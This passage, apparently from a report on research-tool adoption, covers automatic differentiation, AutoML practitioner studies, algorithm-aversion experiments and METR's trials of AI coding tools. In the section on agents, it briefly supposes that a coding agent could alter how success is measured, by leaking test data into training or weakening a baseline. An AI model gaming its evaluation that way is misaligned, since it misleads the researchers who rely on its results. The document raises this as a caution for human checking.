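Automatic differentiation was not new when deep learning became popular. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) traces it to the beginning of the computer age. The paper notes that its backward method is older and more general than backpropagation, the version that neural-network researchers knew, and that people in machine learning still made "scant use of available tools". *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, 2015) describes machine learning and automatic differentiation as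 fields that had been largely unaware of each other and had sometimes discovered the same results separately. Some researchers therefore never considered whether the tools were worth using.

Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook followed with PyTorch soon afterwards. Both are free frameworks for building neural networks, with automatic differentiation built in. In PyTorch, the example above takes five lines:

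```
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
b = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
L = (3 * w + b - 10) ** 2
L.backward()
print(w.grad, b.grad)   # -18 and -6
```

The fourth line does all the differentiation. Anyone who trains a network this way uses the technique, whether or not they have heard of it, so it became almost universal as the frameworks spread. Researchers no longer had to find a separate tool and adapt their code to it, though the mathematics had not changed. Demand had also grown, because researchers were trying many new network designs, and each would have needed new formulas without it. In the same years, many researchers still tuned hyperparameters by hand.

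### What the fast cases have in common

| Tool | Cost of a check | Fit with existing work | Who gained | Guide to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low for crystallographers, high for drug designers | Good, through existing databases and software | The researcher using it | A score for each amino acid |
| Equivalence checking | Low | Good, with no specification to write | The chip maker | A proof or a mismatch |
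| Automatic differentiation | Low | Good once in the frameworks | The researcher using it | None, but exact up to rounding |
| Property checking | Low for the proof, higher for the properties | Poor without ready-made checks | The chip maker, though managers could not easily see it | A proof or a counterexample |
| Proof assistants before Lean's growth | Low | Poor, with every proof to rewrite | Few people | A complete check |
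| Robots in university laboratories | Often another experiment | Poor when protocols change | Often later members of the laboratory | Usually none |

Good fit with existing work is the best-supported cause of rapid adoption. It separates the fast cases from the slow ones, and the pattern holds even when the underlying technique stays the same. Automatic differentiation spread after it moved into the frameworks, ready-made checks spread faster than property checking, and Facebook's developers fixed Infer's warnings once they appeared during code review. Each comparison has a different weakness, such as the growing demand for gradients in the case of automatic differentiation, but all three give the same result. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also calls integration the bottleneck for AI in science, and says AlphaFold probably benefited from being free, accessible and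 accurate. Being free cannot explain much by itself, since leading proof assistants were free too.

Where tools were taken up quickly, the person or company that did the extra work also got most of the benefit. By contrast, people who wrote formal proofs got little credit, and doctoral students often leave before they see the benefit of a laboratory robot. This difference recurs, but it is easier to identify who gained from a tool after it has succeeded than to predict who will.

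Having output that is easy to check is clearly not enough for a tool to be adopted quickly, as the history of proof assistants shows. It may not be necessary either, since AI coding tools spread quickly at the company with the doubling target, although reviewers there had to do the extra checking.

Differences in uptake may also reflect how useful each tool was, rather than how well it fitted into existing work. AlphaFold replaced months of work with a search that takes seconds, at least where a prediction was good enough, while a formal proof took many times as long to write as an ordinary one. If the gain is large enough, people may put up with frictions that would stop them using a less useful tool. Three successes are too few to separate the two explanations, because the tools that fitted in well also saved a lot of work.

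Expensive errors may speed up adoption, but this is a guess. Only the chip case supports it, and even there the graphics division needed a campaign almost thirty years later. It is also a guess that confidence scores speed up adoption. They plainly helped crystallographers decide which parts of a prediction to keep, but automatic differentiation spread without them, and property checking spread slowly even though a proof or a counterexample is a clearer guide than a score.

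## Interviews and surveys: AutoML and the people who build models

Many machine learning researchers who adopted automatic differentiation still chose their models' settings by hand, although AutoML tools could have done it for them. Unlike mathematicians offered a proof assistant or biologists offered a robot, they were good programmers who knew roughly how the tools worked. That makes AutoML the closest precedent for automating AI research. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, so it consists of people's own accounts of what they do and why.

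### How AutoML searches

A user gives an AutoML tool a set of choices, called the search space, and a way to score models, usually by accuracy on data kept out of training. The choices can include hyperparameters, the type of model, the data preparation steps and the structure of a neural network. The tool picks a combination, trains a model with it, scores the model and repeats until time runs out.

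Mila's tuning tool, Oríon, needs little code for this. In one example, a script trains a small network to tell species of iris apart, and the user wants a good learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights. Two extra lines at the end of the script report the error to Oríon:

```
from orion.client import report_objective
report_objective(1 - accuracy)
```

The user then starts the script through Oríon:

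```
orion hunt -n test --exp-max-trials 10 \
    python train.py --lr~'loguniform(0.0001, 0.1)'
```

Oríon tries ten learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. The "loguniform" distribution spreads them evenly over factors of ten, so a rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

By default, Oríon picks the values at random, which often works better than a grid. Suppose a researcher has time for nine training runs and must choose two settings, of which only the learning rate matters much. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random draws test nine. This helps in practice because researchers rarely know in advance which settings matter.

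Neither method learns from its results. Bayesian optimization does, by predicting the error for values it has not tried and estimating how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.1 have given errors of 20%, 15%, 9% and 35%. The program might then predict:

| Untried learning rate | Predicted error | Uncertainty | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17% | ±1 | 16% |
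| 0.002 | 8% | ±2 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 12% | ±8 | 4% |

One simple rule is to try the value with the best optimistic estimate. Here that is 0.01, even though 0.002 has the better prediction, because the program has little information about the wide gap between 0.001 and 0.1. If 0.01 performs badly, the predictions change and the search probably moves back towards 0.002. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes several other families of methods, including some that improve a whole population of candidates at once.

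Neural architecture search applies the same idea to a network's structure, which includes how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. If a network has 20 layers and each can be one of five types, there are about 95 trillion possible networks. Training even a few thousand of them takes a lot of compute, so many methods use weight sharing. They train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, then score each candidate using the large network's weights instead of training it from scratch. This takes far less compute, but it can rank the candidates wrongly.

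### When random search was good enough

For several years it was unclear whether these elaborate methods were better than picking architectures at random. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared ENAS, a leading method, with a random search that stopped unpromising candidates early. Random search did at least as well on two standard tests, one with text and one with images. With weight sharing added, it achieved the best result of any architecture search up to that point on the text test. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes another comparison, in which random search found better building blocks than any other method did for recurrent networks, which process sequences.

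Simple arithmetic helps explain this. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, the best of k random candidates falls on average in about the top 100/k percent of the search space. With 50 candidates that is the top 2%, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is in the top 5%. The quality of the top 2% depends on who designed the space. In these tests, experts had already filled it with architectures that work well, so they had made most of the difficult choices before the search began.

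Random search does worse when the search space is large and good architectures are rare. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried progressively larger search spaces for image recognition and object detection, and found realistic tasks on which weight sharing gave substantial gains over random search. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as a strong baseline.

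Many researchers who ignored architecture search in its early years were therefore probably right to do so, particularly because its developers often left out the comparison that would have shown whether it was worth using. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, complained that many papers avoided testing against random search, despite its simplicity. But this doesn't justify tuning by hand, because random search is also automatic, and anyone who can train a model can implement it in a few lines of code.

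### How many people used it

Five studies asked practitioners about AutoML. *AutoML Adoption in ML Software* (van der Blom, Serban and colleagues, 2021) measured how far teams had adopted it. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) and *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) interviewed people who had used it at work. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) also interviewed people with no plans to use it. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey with a test of the tools.

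| Study | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|
| van der Blom and colleagues | Surveys with 307 and 67 responses, 2 interviews | How far have teams adopted AutoML? |
| Xin and colleagues | 16 interviews with users | How does it fit into a whole project? |
| Crisan and Fiore-Gartland | 29 interviews: 8 active users, 10 people experimenting, 11 non-users | How do companies use it, and how do people supervise it? |
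| Sun and colleagues | 19 interviews with users | What gets in the way, and how do users cope? |
| Calefato and colleagues | 12 tools on 2 datasets, 45 users surveyed, 5 follow-up interviews | How good are the tools, and how do software engineers use them? |

In the larger of their surveys, van der Blom and colleagues asked whether teams automated model selection and hyperparameter tuning. Of the 307 respondents, 31% answered "not at all", 35% "partially", 26% "mostly" and 8% "completely". So 69% reported at least some automation, but the share who used it routinely is probably closer to the 34% who answered "mostly" or "completely". In the smaller survey, about 20% had not adopted this practice at all, and automatic design of model structure was clearly less common. Teams with at least two years' experience used automatic tuning more than most newer teams did, which fits poorly with the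 idea that AutoML mainly helps beginners.

People who do use AutoML supervise it. Of the 45 users surveyed by Calefato and colleagues, a third used it regularly and about half used it only on selected projects. None of them let it run without human involvement, and about half chose the methods and settings themselves before it started. The survey can't show how common AutoML is, because it recruited people with experience of it and excluded six respondents who had never used it.

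Published papers suggest less automation than these surveys do. Bouthillier and Varoquaux asked conference authors about one particular paper instead of their team's general habits, and found that almost half of the papers with tuned models used manual tuning. The question also matters because a team that runs grid searches can truthfully say it automates its tuning. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) found even more manual work in a narrower field. It reviewed 99 studies that use deep learning to predict how a program's settings affect its performance. In 63 of them, the researchers set their own models' hyperparameters by hand, and another 25 used grid search.

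A survey by Hasebrook and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of advanced methods. Among their 71 respondents, Bayesian optimization was the most widely used method after manual tuning, ahead of grid and random search, and only about 15% had ever relied on a single method. But people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about tuning are probably more interested in tuning than most, and only 31 of the 71 finished the questionnaire.

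### Capable tools, with an uncertain choice between them

Calefato and colleagues tested how well the tools classified software developers' comments by emotional tone. On comments from GitHub, the best tool, DataRobot, classified 92% correctly, matching both a specialised research program and a language model that researchers had trained further for the task. On comments from Jira, a system for tracking bugs, four tools reached 87%, one percentage point above the specialised program.

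The paper's claim that AutoML can outperform models built by researchers therefore rests on a very small difference. Matching a specialist's work automatically is still useful, but not every tool could do it. IBM's tool classified only 58% of the GitHub comments correctly, and AutoGoal, which ranked in the middle on GitHub, had the lowest accuracy on Jira. A practitioner who tried one tool and found it poor could easily have misjudged the others, much as Coverity's customers judged a bug finder by its first few reports.

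### Computing cost and habit

Bouthillier and Varoquaux think researchers most likely use such simple tuning methods because training a model many times takes a lot of computing power. Interviews support this explanation. Several users interviewed by Xin and colleagues complained that large searches ran out of memory or took too long. One biomedical researcher had to remove slow operations from the search space so that the search would run on her laboratory's limited equipment, and another researcher went back to manual work for large models. An industrial developer told van der Blom and colleagues that searching the full range of architectures would cost too much, so designing them with expert knowledge was more practical.

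But the compute required does not explain why researchers who did automate chose grid search. Experiments in the conference survey typically tuned about four settings in at most 50 training runs. That is too few for a grid to test three values of each setting, which would take 81 runs. Fifty random draws would test up to 50 values of each setting with about the same amount of compute.

Some of the reasons Hasebrook and colleagues heard are social. Two academics chose grid search because readers in their field knew it, whereas they would have had to explain Bayesian optimization in a paper about something else. Another thought Bayesian optimization was better suited to the work but tuned by hand because the research community did not value such methods. Interviewees also followed their colleagues, who usually tuned by hand in one research group and used Bayesian optimization in another. More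 computing power would not change these incentives and habits.

They are also grounds for caution about the reasons people give. A researcher may find it easier to blame a shortage of computers than to admit not understanding a method. Two of Hasebrook's interviewees did say they had passed over Bayesian optimization because they did not understand it well enough, but others may have been less frank.

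### A small part of the job

AutoML mostly automates training and selecting models, which is only part of the work of building them. The users interviewed by Xin and colleagues spent about half of their time preparing data, and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. Five of the 16 users said they spent only a fraction of their time on model development. Even if everything except data preparation took no time, a project would finish only twice as fast. The maximum speedup from AutoML is smaller, because the other half of the work also includes explaining results and deploying models.

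Crisan and Fiore-Gartland heard the same from companies. One participant described writing a lot of code to prepare the data and a tiny amount for the model, then doing the remaining work to deliver it to the customer. A manager estimated that combining data from different sources took 40–50% of the team's time. These teams welcomed automated modeling, but it did not remove the work that was slowing them down.

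A tool can even add to the preparation. One of Xin's interviewees had to restructure the data for each project just so that a cloud service would accept it, which raises the setup time s in the delegation rule every time. The industrial developer interviewed by van der Blom and colleagues saw little reason to spend time on AutoML when deadlines were short and ordinary machine learning was already giving customers an improvement.

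On a five-point scale, Xin's interviewees gave AutoML an average of 4.1 for saving time and 3.88 for improving the final model. One of them examined 50 models in the time a team working by hand took to review two or three. Another, who was new to machine learning, took longer with the tool because it suggested many unfamiliar models, which the interviewee was curious about and spent a long time exploring by hand.

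### Problems that did not fit the tool

General-purpose tools work best on common problems, and many users had uncommon ones. Sun and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was testing a voice-based diary with a commercial AutoML service. The service often heard "7 to 9" as "729", and she could not adjust it, so she asked her participants to say "7 to 9 in the morning". A health organisation in Kenya was building its own AutoML platform because it needed a system that understood Swahili and expected its own to be cheaper. Two other companies also turned to their own tools because general-purpose ones did not suit the form of their data.

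Tools may not cover the choices involved in preparing data. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out that someone who tries several ways of cleaning a dataset is already tuning by hand, perhaps without realising it. They may have to write custom code to automate the choice. Goals can also be hard to specify. One person interviewed by Hasebrook and colleagues tuned by hand because the model's output had to change smoothly, which is easier to recognise on a graph than to turn into a score. Another complained that tuning programs usually cannot take account of relationships between settings that a person can work out beforehand.

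Some companies can't use a cloud service, however good it is, because privacy rules bar them from uploading their data to outside servers. Other users in Sun's study removed or masked sensitive information before uploading their data, but this can make the resulting model worse.

### Understanding, checking and blame

Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people, six of whom said they went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high. They had to be able to explain why a model looked the way it did and to answer for its mistakes. More information about the tool's workings did not necessarily help. One researcher gave a tool the highest possible mark for transparency because it recorded everything, but still had no idea what the architectures it produced were doing and would not deploy them.

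People can also trust a tool's results while finding its process opaque. In the survey by Calefato and colleagues, 73% had high or very high confidence in the results, while 51% rated the transparency of the process as low or very low. The sample probably excludes people whom the lack of transparency had put off entirely, since everyone in it was still interested enough in AutoML to answer questions about it. Experiments can test such attitudes more directly than interviews.

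Users had practical reasons to check AutoML results. One of Xin's interviewees got a model with a reported accuracy of 94%, could not get close to that figure outside the tool, and eventually stopped using AutoML. Another warned that their tool detected target leakage (training data that accidentally contain the answer) only when the leaked data matched the answer almost perfectly.

Both people interviewed by van der Blom and colleagues worried about overfitting, and an automated search makes it more likely. Suppose a tool compares 50 models on 1,000 examples, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. Some will score higher than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 92% on average, and the extra two points will disappear on new data. The gap is smaller when the models make similar mistakes and larger when the tool compares more of them. A final test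 on fresh examples gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the user doesn't then tune on those examples.

Many of Xin's interviewees checked more thoroughly, by also building a model by hand. Checking this way takes about as long as the task itself, so AutoML saves no time. It may still find a better model. One researcher said it had found models they would never have tried, and that these beat their usual choices.

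Most users settled on a limited role for AutoML. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found companies using it to speed up routine work, build quick prototypes, and let people with little training make their own models. Experts were uneasy about that last use, and some wanted only data scientists to have access to the tools. One participant in the study by Sun and colleagues considered AutoML a promising research topic but would not use it at work.

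The samples in these studies are small, and except for Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's 11 non-users, the interviewees had mostly used AutoML or were at least trying it. They can therefore tell us more about why people use it sparingly than about why others never start. Van der Blom and colleagues recognised this and wanted to interview non-adopters. The tools have also changed since these studies. Even the 2025 review by Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, *Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML Tools*, which lists 18 benefits and 25 limitations, drew on material published between 2017 and 2022.

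### From AutoML to agents

An ordinary AutoML tool chooses from options that someone has listed. An agent built on a language model can write the training code, start a run, read the error messages and decide what to change next, including things that nobody thought to list. AlphaEvolve similarly works on code, so at Klarna it could rewrite parts of a training pipeline, whereas a tuning tool could only have adjusted the pipeline's settings.

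Agents should remove some of the obstacles that practitioners described. One person Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed disliked tuning tools because they required extra code to wrap each model and run it on a cluster. An agent can write that code and reshape data for a particular tool. It can also start from settings that worked in published research on similar models, which had been one of the main advantages of tuning by hand. A user can ask in plain words for smooth output, although someone or something still has to judge whether the output is smooth.

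Experiments run by an agent still need computing time. If a training run occupies a machine for a day, 50 runs take 50 machine-days, whether a person or an agent starts them. An agent that chooses runs well may need fewer of them, but it also makes it almost effortless to request more. Hasebrook's interviewees already described tension between colleagues over shared computers.

Results may become harder to check, because an agent that can edit the whole program can also change how it measures success. It might let test examples into the training data or compare a new method with a badly tuned old one. A conventional tuner that can only alter the learning rate cannot make those mistakes. The researcher therefore has to check the experiment as well as the winning score, and may understand the experiment less well after letting the agent do all the work than after tuning by hand.

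None of the five practitioner studies can show whether AI researchers now use agents for work they would not give to AutoML. Companies' usage records, such as Anthropic's internal figures, are more direct evidence of what their staff delegate, but only a few companies publish them. For tuning, someone could repeat Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey and ask authors who or what chose their settings. A researcher who already has a coding agent open to write training scripts can ask it to tune the model too, without looking for a separate tool. The survey would need careful wording, because that researcher might truthfully answer that they have never used AutoML, just as some people use automatic differentiation without knowing its name.

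## Experiments: trust in automated judgement and the speed of work with AI

Many AutoML users, including those Sun and colleagues interviewed, complain that they can't see how a tool reached its results. Interviews can't show whether this deters people from using a tool, or whether a tool they like saves them time. In experiments, researchers can test the first by giving similar groups different information about the same tool, and the second by randomly choosing when people may use it.

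### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react when they see an accurate model make mistakes. In the first study, 361 participants predicted how well past business students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group practised on 15 students and learned the true result for each, a second saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Participants then chose whether their own next ten forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

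The model was the better choice for every group. In this and two similar studies, people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's, and in two studies about airline passenger numbers, almost twice as large. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model do better than the human forecaster, although in one study this difference could have been due to chance.

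Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it in all four studies, but seeing a person's larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in that person in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in both still chose the human. The delegation rule assumes that work done by hand succeeds, and these participants seem to have judged human forecasts almost as generously.

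Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate studies, but it suggests that people resist a model most when it would replace their own judgement.

### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers looked for a way to get people to use a model they knew was imperfect. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it.

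The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model. In a later study with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or up to 5 points, and to 68% when the limit was 2. A two-point adjustment gives almost no control over a model that is typically off by 17.5 points. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made more accurate predictions than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

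More freedom could undo this benefit. In another study, participants who could replace half of the model's forecasts with their own chose to use the model much more often than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but they were no more accurate. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to use it again after seeing it fail.

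This may help explain why AutoML users often choose some of the settings themselves, and why programmers accept suggestions they can edit. Some of that supervision improves the result, but people might want it even if it didn't.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people trusting algorithms more than other people. They asked 202 participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. Logg and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

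(second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed that the man weighed 143 pounds (he weighed 164) would have moved to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to 149 if they thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice they thought was an algorithm's when they forecast which songs would be popular and whether one stranger would find another attractive. A group of 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list on decision-making, had predicted the opposite for attraction.

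The two sets of findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the earlier experiments, too, people who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it at least as often as they chose the human. People seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it err.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past performance. In this version, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Expertise reduced reliance further. National security professionals, who make forecasts for their jobs, gave little weight to advice from any source. They forecast world events less accurately than members of the public who had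 received the same advice from an algorithm.

Other research suggests that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on the task and on the algorithm's record. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that consumers hesitate to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, though the attraction experiment is a counterexample. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a study that had reported a general preference for human medical care. They found that people preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. People may trust an algorithm more after reading that it has a better record than a person than after watching it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person does.

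Researchers deciding whether to use a tool are usually experts, compare it with their own work and see its failures first-hand, all of which make aversion more likely. But most of these experiments tested students or online workers, who had to commit to a model for a whole series of forecasts. Researchers can often check each result and use only the good ones, so a few errors need not make them reject the tool entirely.

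### Data scientists and models they did not build

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment much closer to research work. They gave 30 professional data scientists up to half an hour to build a model that predicts heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half wrote code, starting from a template, and the other half used AutoDS, an experimental AutoML tool that prepares the data, trains several models and ranks them.

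| | Writing code | Using AutoDS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to build models | 15 minutes for the first | Under 5 minutes for eight |
| Average score of the final model | 0.899 | 0.919 |
| Participants who made mistakes | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Confidence in the final model, out of 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average for those writing code leaves out the seven who made mistakes, such as testing a model on the same data they had trained it on. AutoDS users got slightly better models and avoided such mistakes, but they were less confident about using their models.

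Their low confidence may have been reasonable, since a model trained on 303 patients probably doesn't deserve much confidence, whoever or whatever built it. Several participants wanted to talk to doctors before relying on such a model. The participants who wrote code may have been too confident, since almost half of them had made a mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effort these participants put into their models made them surer of the results. Effort may have affected AutoDS users too. Seven of the 15 submitted a model that didn't have the highest score, in some cases one they had already spent time inspecting or adjusting.

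The tool also did not help them finish much sooner. AutoDS users took 29 of the 30 minutes available, including an average of about ten minutes studying the ranking and four looking at individual models. They spent most of the time they had saved on understanding what the tool had done. This led to better choices, since users who examined more models tended to pick more accurate ones.

All 15 participants said they wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work, even though they had low confidence in particular models. Their trust in this kind of software rose from 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5 during the session. They may have answered generously because they were speaking to the people who had built the tool. Still, someone can reasonably like a tool that quickly produces many candidate models while doubting each one until they have checked it.

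Drozdal, Dass and colleagues investigated what information would make people trust automatically built models in *Trust in AutoML* (2020). They showed 20 students with some machine learning experience screenshots from a commercial AutoML tool that had built models to decide on loan applications. The basic version already included several measures of accuracy. An expanded version added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool had created new variables. Only 3 of the 20 students would have deployed one of the models after seeing the basic version, compared with 16 after seeing the expanded one.

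The two additions worked about equally well, and neither made a model more accurate. Better explanations can therefore raise trust whether or not the tool is reliable. They may still help a user notice an error, but Drozdal and colleagues did not test whether the students could tell good models from bad ones. Every student also saw both versions, so some may have guessed the purpose of the comparison.

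The students then ranked 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance metrics came first, followed by performance charts and an account of how the tool had prepared the data. Details about hyperparameters came last, although two students said these would matter more in research than in approving loans. Professionals, or people who had used the tool for months, might rank the list differently.

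### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools save experienced people time on their own work, which none of the experiments above measured. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The developers chose the tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date.

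Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Fortune reported that the result surprised both the developers and the researchers. The developers believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time. METR (2026) later put their overestimate of the benefit at 40 percentage points on average.

The delegation rule suggests one reason AI might slow experts down. Suppose that prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its code take 40 minutes. For a developer who could do the task in an hour, the AI is worth using only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. For a newcomer who would need four hours, it only has to succeed more than one time in six. The 16 developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI than most programmers would.

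It is less clear why they felt faster. Working with AI may take less effort per hour, and people may remember the tasks on which it did well. The gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason for caution about other evidence based on people's impressions, including the high marks that interviewees gave AutoML for saving time.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published the results the following February. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

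| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI. But both intervals from the second trial include zero, so its data are also compatible with AI making no difference.

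A bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half of their tasks, and some refused to take part because of this. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

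These developers were reluctant to stop using AI, though they had surely seen it make plenty of mistakes. Based on the experiments on algorithm aversion, one might have expected those mistakes to put them off. One possible explanation is that developers can edit or discard anything a coding tool produces, which gives them far more control than a two-point adjustment. They can also run the code to see whether it works. And some of them enjoyed using AI, which can keep people attached to a tool even if it saves them little time.

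Withheld tasks can badly distort the result of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI saves a little time on eight of them and a great deal on the other two, and the developer submits only the eight:

| Tasks | Time by hand | Time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight submitted | 40 hours | 38 hours | 5% |
| Two withheld | 10 hours | 2 hours | 80% |
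| All ten | 50 hours | 40 hours | 20% |

The trial would find a saving of 5%, although the saving on the developer's whole workload is 20%. Assigning tasks at random doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Adding participants wouldn't correct it either if they withheld the same kinds of task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, fits this pattern. It estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole second trial, with a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have saved unusually large amounts of time for that half. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that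 favour large savings to show how large the bias could be, and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong, so AI may not have saved an unusual amount of time on some of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

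The study also had problems largely unrelated to selection. Some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

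The second trial is better evidence of adoption than of speed. A sizeable minority of these developers had made AI part of their routine work before anyone could reliably measure whether it made them faster. Their wish to keep using it doesn't prove that it saves time, but distrust was no longer much of an obstacle for them.

### What people think they gain

In a survey from February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and other researchers, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate of how much the value of their work had increased was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

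The two questions differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. The work is much faster, but if the display isn't important to the project, it adds little value, and the researcher would never have built it without AI. An AI company that wants to know how much AI accelerates its research needs to measure the increase in value, so a survey about speed will probably give too high a figure.

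Even the answers about value may be too high. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different people and measures. But METR also examined seven respondents who had answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could check public work by two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

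The median respondent would also have given up an estimated 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. This figure is rough because the question was hypothetical and METR had an AI model estimate the salaries. But it is consistent with the behaviour of the developers who withheld tasks, which is stronger evidence because they passed up real money.

A threefold increase in speed means that tasks take 67% less time, compared with 4–18% less in the second trial. Part of the difference may be real, since the survey covered newer tools and a wider range of work. But the trial probably also understated the speedup, and the survey probably overstated it. The trial lost some of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, while the survey relied on respondents' impressions and probably attracted enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

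METR is considering several changes to its trials, each with a drawback. It could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks but might drive away even more of them. It could set the tasks itself, but then they would no longer be the developers' own work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules, but paying people to work without AI is likely to keep getting more expensive as AI saves them more time.

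## Usage records: AI agents at work outside and inside AI companies

METR's survey respondents had to estimate how they would have worked without AI, which few people can do accurately. Usage records don't depend on such estimates. A code repository stores the author, date and reviewers of every change, and an AI tool's logs store who used it and how much. METR (2026) says such data is plentiful, is cheap to collect and covers a wide range of tasks, but warns that it typically has selection effects because people choose when to use AI and for what.

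Coding agents became part of daily work much faster than most earlier research tools. In surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow, 47% of developers used AI tools daily in 2025 (Chan and colleagues) and over 70% did in 2026 (He and colleagues). Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, by about 235,000 people, and reported that users now average 20 hours a week with it.

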